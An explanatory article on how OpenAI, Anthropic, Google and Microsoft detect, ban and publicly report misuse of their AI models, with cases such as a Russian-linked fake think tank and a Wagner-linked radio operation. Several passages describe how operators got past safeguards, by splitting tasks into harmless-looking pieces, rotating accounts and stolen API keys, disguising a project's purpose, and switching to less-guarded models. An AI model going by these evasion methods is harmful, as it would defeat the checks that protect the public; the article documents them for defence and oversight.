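# How AI developers report the misuse of their models: threat intelligence reports and what they reveal

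## What these reports are and how the practice began

A threat report is a public document in which a company describes malicious activity it found and how it responded. Security firms have published them for well over a decade, mostly about hackers. Since February 2024, some companies that build large AI models have also published reports about people who use those models for hacking, propaganda, fraud or surveillance. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each have a recurring series. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and runs a large security business, took part in the first disclosure.

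An AI developer can see a part of the misuse that others miss. A security firm investigating a break-in finds the malware on the victim's machines, and a social network sees the finished post, but the developer has records of what the operator asked the model for, in which language, and what the model returned.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is a short example of a threat intelligence report, covering a single case. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote in Russian, asked mostly for English comments to post on social media, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed an address in Israel on its website. OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles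 they checked on the site were copied from elsewhere. They also estimated that the audience was small.

### The basic terms

A *threat actor* is a person or group that carries out malicious activity. The term covers both Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) links to a unit of Russian military intelligence, and "frkoo", a French-speaking data thief who appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A *case study* is the part of a report that deals with one actor or campaign.

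An *influence operation* is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The Burke Institute campaign is an example. A Russian official who posted the same opinions under their own name would not be running an influence operation, because the source would not be hidden.

An *account cluster* is a set of accounts that investigators judge to be run by the same actor. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the cluster consists of ChatGPT accounts that wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and produced comments and cartoons against US technology policy. Investigators also have to judge where a cluster ends. OpenAI linked a second set of accounts, on the social media platform X, to the same network because of how the accounts reposted one another. These accounts spread false stories about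 stolen ChatGPT data, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

*Disruption* means interfering with a campaign, usually by banning the accounts involved, and does not necessarily end the campaign. OpenAI disrupted the Burke Institute operators, for example, but their website did not depend on ChatGPT.

Finally, an *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace, such as a domain, a network address or a file fingerprint, that lets others look for the same activity. For example, Anthropic published a domain that frkoo had registered to imitate the French national police, with brackets around the dot so that nobody would open it by accident. Network administrators can search their logs for that domain.

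### What a threat report is not

AI developers publish several other kinds of document about safety, and it is easy to mix them up with threat reports.

A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests of what people could do with it, whereas a threat report describes what people have done with a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) compares the two kinds of evidence. Outside experts had earlier tested GPT-4 for weaknesses and found that it gave only limited help with malicious hacking beyond what public tools already offered. OpenAI judged the behaviour of real hackers on its service to be consistent with that finding.

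A usage-policy notice sets out rules, such as OpenAI's ban on access to its models from Russia. The Burke Institute operators got around that ban with VPNs, which is the kind of fact a threat report includes.

Some transparency reports give only totals, such as the number of accounts closed in a quarter. Threat reports mostly describe individual cases instead. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't work out how common misuse is by counting the case studies.

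Developers also report on misbehaviour by the models themselves, such as when a model deceives its user or oversteps its instructions unprompted. Threat reports cover harm that a person intends. This distinction is harder to see now that attackers hand whole operations to AI agents, but it still applies. In most of the hacking cases in its 2026 report, Anthropic found that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the work, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

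Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers call it illicit when it violates their terms. Illicit distillation fits awkwardly with the other kinds of misuse in these reports because the injured party is the developer itself and the culprit may be a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless write up distillation campaigns the same way as espionage and fraud.

### Before 2024

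Threat intelligence reports are older than today's AI chatbots. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. It identified the group as a unit of the Chinese army and released more than 3,000 indicators so that other organisations could search their own networks for signs of the group. Other firms published similar reports and chose their own names for the groups, so one group may have half a dozen names. For example, Microsoft notes that the group it calls Forest Blizzard overlaps with the one others call APT28 or Fancy Bear.

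Social media companies set a second precedent. After Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Facebook and Twitter came under pressure to show what they were doing about fake accounts, and from 2018 Facebook regularly announced the networks it had removed. These takedown reports focused on accounts, which the platforms investigated and banned. In their own reports, AI developers track groups and list indicators as security firms do, and describe clusters of accounts and the resulting bans as the platforms do.

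### The disclosure of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a post about the same five hacking groups, which both companies regarded as state-affiliated. OpenAI's post was a summary for general readers, while Microsoft's gave the technical detail.

The search began with Microsoft. Its threat intelligence team was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs, and knew some of the infrastructure they used. The team collected activity from that infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own service and close the accounts. This was a sensible way to start, but searching from known infrastructure would tend to find groups that were already known, so it could show little about how many unknown actors were using ChatGPT.

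The five groups' requests were mostly mundane. Forest Blizzard looked into satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to military operations in Ukraine, and asked for help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, searched for think tanks and experts on the country's defence and nuclear programme, drafted material suited to phishing (messages that trick the recipient into giving up access), and asked about software flaws that were already public. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had the model write phishing emails. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.

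The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code and translated messages. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other hacking groups. It also asked for potentially malicious code, and Microsoft reported that the model declined.

Neither company had seen a particularly new technique. Microsoft described the attackers as treating AI as "another productivity tool", and said its research with OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI reached the same conclusion. The finding covered only five groups, using monitored services and models of the GPT-4 generation, so it is weak evidence of what other attackers were doing elsewhere. Microsoft published it anyway because it thought defenders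 should know about early, incremental moves by well-known actors.

Microsoft also proposed a shared vocabulary. Its appendix lists nine ways attackers might use large language models (LLMs), such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", for addition to the catalogues of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. The list was evidently unfinished, since four of its nine labels appear in none of the five profiles. It also omits two labels used in the profiles, one for technical translation and one for commands on a system already broken into.

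Neither post gives the number of accounts, quotes a prompt or lists indicators of compromise, details that a reader would expect in a later report.

In its post, Microsoft announced four principles: it would act against malicious actors who used its AI services, notify other providers when it saw their services misused, exchange information with the rest of the industry, and inform the public. OpenAI committed in its own post to keep reporting on state-affiliated actors. But Microsoft said it would publish "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when warranted", so each company could still decide which cases to make public.

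### The series since then

OpenAI soon began reporting on more than state hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) appeared that May, and OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published in October shortly before the US election, covered both hackers and propagandists. OpenAI published three collections the next year. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), included an apparent surveillance operation of Chinese origin. The second, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, had ten cases, including one about people who mass-produced résumés to obtain remote jobs by deception. The third, published in October, was also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, the company concluded from two years of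 cases that threat actors usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models for different steps of the same job.

From June 2026 OpenAI mostly published one or two cases at a time. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two clusters that probably came from China. The Burke Institute post followed in August. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* appeared on 30 September, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covered one Russian and one Iranian case, appeared on 8 October. Short posts are easy for the press to cover. The security news outlet The Record reported the October cases a day later, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

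They can also be prompt. As far as OpenAI could see, the distillation campaign began in the first week of July, and the public could read about it within three months. But they make it harder to compare one half-year with the next than regular collections do. Counting the posts would not give a reliable number of cases, because OpenAI publishes some cases twice. The "Tech and Tariffs" case, for example, appears both in the June report and on its own page, which is dated 1 June, nine days before OpenAI announced the report.

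Anthropic has published less often and, most recently, at greater length. Its threat reports date from March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. The November 2025 report describes a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. The September 2026 report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic labels the actors it tracks with GTG numbers (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group").

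Google's series comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, or GTIG, which also serves paying security customers. Mandiant, the firm behind the APT1 report, has belonged to Google since 2022, and its influence shows in the evidence GTIG uses. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covered misuse of Gemini accounts, but also advertisements in criminal forums and five pieces of malware with AI functions, three of which attackers had already used in operations. GTIG had published a first analysis, "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI", in January 2025, and it published four more trackers in 2026. The trackers are long; Google estimated a reading time of 44 minutes for the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September and 32 minutes for the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November. A short companion post to the November issue, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security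 built for nonstop defense* (2026), described the threat alongside a Google security product.

Microsoft has no series on the misuse of its models like OpenAI's in the table below. It returned to the subject in March 2026 with "AI as tradecraft", and AI can also come up in its investigations of particular attacks. In July 2026, for instance, it described a scheme to steal data and deliver malware through hotel WiFi, which it named CaptiveCrunch. In September, Anthropic described an operation that used this method and could also report what the attackers had done with Claude.

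| Date | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Five state-affiliated hacking groups |
| 30 May 2024 | OpenAI | Influence operations |
| 9 October 2024 | OpenAI | Collection: hacking and influence operations |
| January 2025 | Google | "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI" |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Collection |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Threat report |
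| June 2025 | OpenAI | Collection of ten cases |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Threat report |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Collection |
| 5 November 2025 | Google | AI Threat Tracker |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A campaign of autonomous attacks |
| February 2026 | Google | AI Threat Tracker |
| 25 February 2026 | OpenAI | Collection |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | "AI as tradecraft" |
| May 2026 | Google | AI Threat Tracker |
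| 10 June 2026 | OpenAI | Two clusters, probably Chinese |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI | The Burke Institute campaign |
| 8 September 2026 | Google | AI Threat Tracker |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Collection in seven areas of harm |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | One distillation campaign |
| 8 October 2026 | OpenAI | Two influence operations |
| 16 November 2026 | Google | AI Threat Tracker |

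The table covers only four companies. Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba also build large models and may also publish such reports, though they are not in the table.

Several of these developers, however, face a technical limit on what they could report, because they release open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, and the developer cannot see how people use them, so misuse has to be discovered in some other way. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team and Google both described malware that APT28, the Russian group from the 2024 disclosure, was using against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, the malware prompted Alibaba's Qwen language model to write commands for collecting documents. It sent the requests through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, so Alibaba would ordinarily have had no record of them. Investigators could read the prompts because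 the attackers had written them into the malware.

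## How a suspicious account becomes a published case

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the usage records that Alibaba lacked when APT28 used Qwen, but far more of them than its staff could read. Investigators therefore need a lead, a reason to look closely at one account. They then work out which other accounts are connected to it, read what the users did, search for the results elsewhere on the internet and ban the accounts. Afterwards the company may change its safeguards, alert others and publish the case.

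GTG-04001, a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, went through most of these steps. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce material for the local station Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, once the influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group.

### Where leads come from

The case began with two invoices, according to *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) by All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the investigative group INPACT. The group had obtained the invoices, from April and May 2026, for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that cost a little over €20 a month each. The billing address was a building with tourist apartments in central Madrid, and one invoice was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui. The invoices also gave two email addresses. The investigators searched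 for other accounts that used these addresses and found a man they identified as Politology's coordinator in the CAR.

They passed this to both companies. OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a set of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. Anthropic confirmed that it had received the tip and was investigating, but had told the group nothing more by the time the article came out on 7 July 2026. In September, Anthropic credited the group with the lead. It described the operator as Politology's media coordinator in Bangui without giving a name, and that description fits the man behind the invoices.

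Perhaps neither company would have found these accounts alone. OpenAI told the investigators that the users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the CAR and done research in public sources. All Eyes on Wagner pointed out that such tasks would not immediately set off a safeguard.

Classifiers, the automated systems that label prompts, outputs or accounts as likely to break the rules, work better when a single request looks dangerous. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

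Users can try to evade classifiers by splitting a job into pieces that look harmless. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then moved to a new account. OpenAI caught this user through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it did not explain.

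Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. To find such patterns without having staff read individual chats, Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it described in a December 2024 paper. Claude notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and short description for each group, under instructions to leave out personal details. Clio drops groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts browse the descriptions, from broad topics to narrow ones. In an early use of Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

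Clio also led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking malware developer, described in its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so detection before release would have had to be very fast. Clio is also probably a poor way to spot one person with an unusual request, because it requires a minimum group size to protect privacy.

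A lead can also come from how somebody connects. On 22 October 2024, North Korean hackers who target software developers with fake job offers created four Claude accounts, using network addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before anyone had typed a prompt, and the hackers abandoned the other two. A ban at this stage is about as early as a developer can act, but the method works only on addresses and domains that someone has already exposed. Microsoft's 2024 search had the same weakness.

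Finally, investigators search for misuse without an alert. Anthropic credited "ad hoc threat hunting" with finding two of its largest hacking cases of 2025. One involved an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, and the other a Chinese actor whose campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure lasted nine months. Skilled investigators found important cases, but the routine systems had apparently not flagged them first.

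Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. One was GTG-04001, and the other was a Kenyan campaign discovered after OpenAI shared information about a banned actor returning to ChatGPT. Anthropic said it found the other seven through its own detections or investigations, but it rarely explained what had first raised suspicion, since operators could use that information to hide.

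### From one account to a cluster

Investigators next search for the rest of the account cluster by looking for accounts that share the first one's network addresses, payment details or habits. For GTG-04001, Anthropic reported a single Claude account, while OpenAI found several accounts on its own service from the same two invoices.

Investigators can't assume that each account belongs to a different person, or to only one. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write false news in support of a political party. An investigator who found only three of them would have underestimated the campaign's size. In another case, Anthropic discovered that one account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer was drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses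 that includes smallpox, and the others may have had nothing to do with it.

Stolen credentials make it even harder to identify who is misusing a model. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, collected other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist's tools switched between the keys so that malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. Anyone who treated each key as one user would have blamed the owners for the hacktivist's requests.

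Investigators sometimes link accounts by their content. Anthropic linked several people working for the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, although they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. They used the same AI agent platform, with the same playbook in every workspace. That alone would be fairly weak evidence, because people copy each other's prompts, but at least four of them also worked for the movement's official media.

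A correctly identified cluster of accounts can still contain a lot of innocent activity. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. The company banned "accounts associated with the actors" but did not say whether these included the eight.

### Reading the activity

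Once investigators have a cluster, they read a sample of the conversations, along with any files and code the users uploaded. In one case, radio listeners in Bangui heard what sounded like local news. Anthropic could see in the conversations that the operator had supplied the topic and talking points, told Claude to include lines favourable to Russia and hostile to France, and asked it to remove formatting that would reveal the text was written by AI.

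It could also see how the operation managed its staff. Claude drafted a three-strike dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The operation also had forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and a regularly updated file on opposition politicians. Claude refused one request outright, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

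OpenAI described only translation, summaries and research by accounts linked to the same invoices, so the operation could look much less harmful to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic also saw the operation only from partway through, and it concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had happened before anyone sent Claude a prompt.

A user's conversations can mislead investigators because users lie to the model. The extortionist in the August 2025 report told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Users' boasts are also unreliable. A ChatGPT user who produced comments on Chinese political themes claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could find no independent evidence of this.

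To compare cases, investigators have to convert conversations into a more uniform format. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, for a total of 13,873 observations. It left out the other accounts it had banned because it lacked enough detail about them to do the matching.

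Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or possible impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Their method adds the components instead, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. That seems right for deciding whom to investigate, although it also means that the score does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

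### The privacy of the conversations

Clio can reveal a pattern across a group of conversations without exposing anyone, but bans apply to individual accounts. Investigators therefore eventually have to single out an account and read what its user wrote, often believing that no human would see it.

The companies' policies allow staff to read some users' conversations. In 2025 Anthropic's published position was that employees could not open conversations by default. It made exceptions where a user had agreed, for instance by sending feedback on a chat, and where staff needed to enforce the usage policy, in which case only designated trust and safety staff had access. It could keep the text of conversations flagged by its systems for up to two years. OpenAI's policies also let authorised staff view conversations to investigate abuse. The policies give users some notice, but the company decides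 when enforcement requires reading a conversation.

Privacy is a harder question when the people affected were never suspects or never knowingly used the product. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a network of dating apps whose operators used Claude to play thousands of invented people. At least 25,000 users had talked to these personas, and the apps had advertised the service as fully human. In some of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In its distillation cases, Anthropic found confidential material from customers of the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had forwarded their requests to Claude without telling them. Those customers had no chance to read or accept Anthropic's privacy policy.

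Searches can also be broad. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A person or an automated system had to examine that work to establish that it was ordinary. Anthropic did not publish how many conversations its staff read for these cases, or how many belonged to people who broke no rule, so outsiders can't judge whether the intrusion was proportionate.

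But stronger privacy makes misuse harder to detect. Some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires retaining some data and doing some checks on who the user is. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being able to see more user data, but the case supports its conclusion, because a developer can't go back and read a conversation it never stored.

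### Following the content off the platform

Anthropic can see in detail how an influence operation is planned, but it writes that "our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." To find out what happened next, it relies on open-source research (searches of websites, social media and public records), data from other platforms, and published reporting.

The GTG-04001 case relied heavily on outside research. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) had reported that Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. The article drew on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents, which showed $1,525,105 for influence work in the Central African Republic between January and October 2024. The investigation *Russian agents* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026), to which a member of All Eyes on Wagner contributed, had found that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service,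 the SVR, now oversaw the network and financed it through two front companies.

The people who supplied the tip also supplied much of the evidence about who was behind the account. Anthropic contributed the record of what the user did with Claude, which no outsider could have obtained. The two bodies of evidence fit together well, but they are not fully independent, because Anthropic's investigators already had a name when they began. Attribution has its own standards for how companies should weigh such evidence.

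Anthropic also used outside research to estimate the operation's reach. It placed the operation in Category Four of the six-category Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the material daily on FM radio, and it also appeared on Telegram channels and in local news outlets. Anthropic published no estimate of how many people listened.

The simplest check is to search for the exact words the model wrote. OpenAI traced German-language posts to a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers. A website in a known Russian network then copied the channel's posts word for word. In another case, OpenAI counted 220 comments that an operation had generated about a Pakistani activist. It found 199 comments visible under the matching TikTok video and inferred that most of them were artificial.

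The method fails when someone edits the text or sends it privately. One network used ChatGPT to translate messages offering $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy, along with offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent them. The Bangladeshi operator's videos seemed to appear on several channels, but Anthropic never identified which channels had published the full output.

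Users sometimes tell the model about the results of their operations. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had Claude build dashboards for its fake accounts, and one recorded millions of likes and views for a government official. Anthropic could not verify the numbers, which came from the company's own software. In hacking cases, by contrast, an agent that runs commands inside a victim's network sends the results back to the model, so the developer may see part of the break-in itself.

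### What a ban stops

When the evidence is good enough, the company bans the accounts. For GTG-04001, Anthropic banned the user's account and the organisation behind it. This cut off access to the model used for writing, translation and personnel management, but the radio station kept its frequency, staff and contacts in Russian state media, none of which Anthropic controls.

The limits are clearer in the case of GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. Its three programmes were a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic variant. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance and control code, another doing research and a third reviewing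 the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through because the users hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it.

The group test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the users returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic found no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It discovered the activity in an internal investigation, banned the accounts and passed information to government and industry partners.

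Before the ban, the Yemeni group had already built a set of simulation tools that ran offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, and the ban could not stop it from using them. The group did lose the engineering help it had been getting from Claude, including for its next failed test, and that may have slowed the work considerably. The size of the effect depends on how good the offline tools were and whether the group could get another model, and Anthropic reported neither. In the same part of its report, Anthropic defined "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation", but for the Yemeni group that can only be true of the operation on Claude.

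The timing of a ban makes a large difference. The North Korean accounts that Anthropic banned before their first prompt were of no use to their owners. But a consultant in Mali had already used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards when Anthropic closed the account. The finished system ran on local models inside the country, and Anthropic acknowledged that closing the account did not affect it.

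Banned users also come back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days and was soon working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic watched some of this second round and learned that the operator had added a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. A ban can therefore stop the developer from observing an actor who moves elsewhere for good.

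Sometimes another company can do more than the AI developer. OpenAI banned the accounts of the malware developer who used one account per conversation, but the malware, disguised as a video game tool, was already spreading through a public code repository. At OpenAI's request, the company hosting the repository took it down, which probably protected more people than the bans did.

### Changing the safeguards and telling others

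Each case also gives the developer examples of what it missed. After GTG-04001, Anthropic built automated detections from the operation's patterns of behaviour. Earlier, it had responded to the 2025 extortion case by starting work on a classifier for that type of activity. It had also improved how it matches outside indicators with activity on Claude, in response to a scheme that placed North Korean workers in remote jobs. After studying the 832 accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that classifiers had been changed to catch the techniques most common among high-risk actors.

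A better filter on some models may only shift misuse to others. Anthropic found a researcher who had sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher was using two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged had kept the help mostly clerical. Two other researchers were redesigning toxins that could be used as medicines or weapons. The biological classifier largely let them proceed because it was designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons. No filter can reliably determine a specialist's intentions from a technical question, so Anthropic restricted the most advanced capabilities to vetted users.

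Companies also share their findings with other companies, victims and governments, mostly in private. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of how the dating apps had evaded app store review, and notified other AI developers whose models the operators had used. Shared findings can also start an investigation at another company, as when a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Chinese-origin network that was arguing both sides of American political disputes. The weakness of this sharing is that the sender often cannot make the recipient act.

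### The decision to publish

Publication is the last step, and most cases never reach it. The companies have not published a rule for choosing which cases to publish. Anthropic prefers notable and novel cases, so it leaves out most of the ordinary ones. Some of those appear only in aggregate, among the 832 anonymised accounts.

A developer that publishes a case must also decide whom to identify. In its five biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and some details of the organisms and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, and it did not claim that they intended harm. It disclosed much more about GTG-04001, naming the station, Politology and the SVR, but not the operator.

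By September, less of that case was still secret. Two months earlier, All Eyes on Wagner had named its suspect, described OpenAI's suspensions and told readers that Anthropic was looking into the account. But only Anthropic could disclose what its user had asked Claude to do, including the work on contracts, staff scoring and forged documents, and it could have kept those details private.

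## What a case study contains

A case study has to explain who the users were, what they did with the model, what they did without it and how far the campaign spread. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute, for example, covers these under the headings "Actor", "AI activity", "Non-AI activity" and "Impact". Case studies about hacking include similar information but add technical parts, such as lists of indicators and codes from a catalogue of attack techniques.

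### The Burke Institute case under its four headings

The "Actor" part covers the Russian-speaking users and their VPNs. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned or name a person, agency or company as the sponsor.

This part also contains a clue from the institute's website, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models. One article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their coalition of social democrats, liberals and greens the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer would be unlikely to use it. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. The word is good evidence that the author wrote in a Slavic language, though not necessarily Russian, but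 it can't show who the author worked for.

Under "AI activity", OpenAI described what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. They mostly asked for posts promoting the institute's articles, and these posts then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users but posted little else. The operators also generated replies to real Substack writers, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel.

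One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. The summaries may have been for a supervisor, since a freelance designer would have had little use for them, but OpenAI did not suggest this.

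The case study describes most of the deception under "Non-AI activity". The website claimed to have Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts, dated from September 2025 to May 2026, and found that 34 were copied. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole site, but even an unrepresentative sample of an honest publisher's articles would be very unlikely to include so many copies.

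Some of the copies also had false authors. The site credited an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, to a professor at Nottingham. It attributed a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used Howell's photograph. One of the real authors was Kate Hooper, so whoever looked for a portrait may have confused the two names.

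The site's other main product was a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, accompanied by polemical reports on Western countries. ChatGPT had not written those either. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

In the brief "Impact" part, OpenAI reported that typical posts drew few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but OpenAI did not estimate how many were real people. It placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, and thought the institution the operators had built mattered more than the audience they had reached.

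### The institute's reply

The institute objected after the French newspaper *Le Monde* covered OpenAI's findings. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the institute rejected the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank. It argued that if third parties use its name or cite its index, that "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding" or a shared purpose.

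This is true in general, since anyone can promote a think tank without its knowledge, but it does not fit the evidence very well. According to OpenAI, text from ChatGPT appeared on the institute's own Substack account, and the copied articles were on its own website. A third party could be responsible only if it controlled both the account and the website.

The statement was also incomplete. Brandt pointed out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the statement did not address a denial by UNICEF, which the website listed as a partner. No one had signed the statement, and the institute does not list a founder or leader.

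Several people have checked the list of experts without relying on OpenAI's data. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute, which offered one of her articles for download. Two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the Council's current or former experts on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute. Meta, after reviewing information from OpenAI, disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It reported that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

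These checks strongly support the claim that the institute borrowed its reputation. They offer much less support for the claim that its promoters were in Russia, for which the main evidence is OpenAI's account records.

After OpenAI published the report, the institute's website changed the author of the migration article from Howell to Hooper, evidently in response. In press coverage of the report, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that all 34 copied articles had the wrong authors, but OpenAI had said this of only some of them.

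### Names for actors

OpenAI gives many influence operations and scams a nickname, such as "Sneer Review", "High Five", "Uncle Spam" and "Wrong Number" in its June 2025 collection. It also uses names that other companies had already given to actors, such as Keyhole Panda and STORM-2035. Anthropic assigns GTG numbers. Google uses the system it acquired with Mandiant, in which a new cluster of activity gets a UNC number, for "uncategorized", and may get a name such as APT45 once analysts know more.

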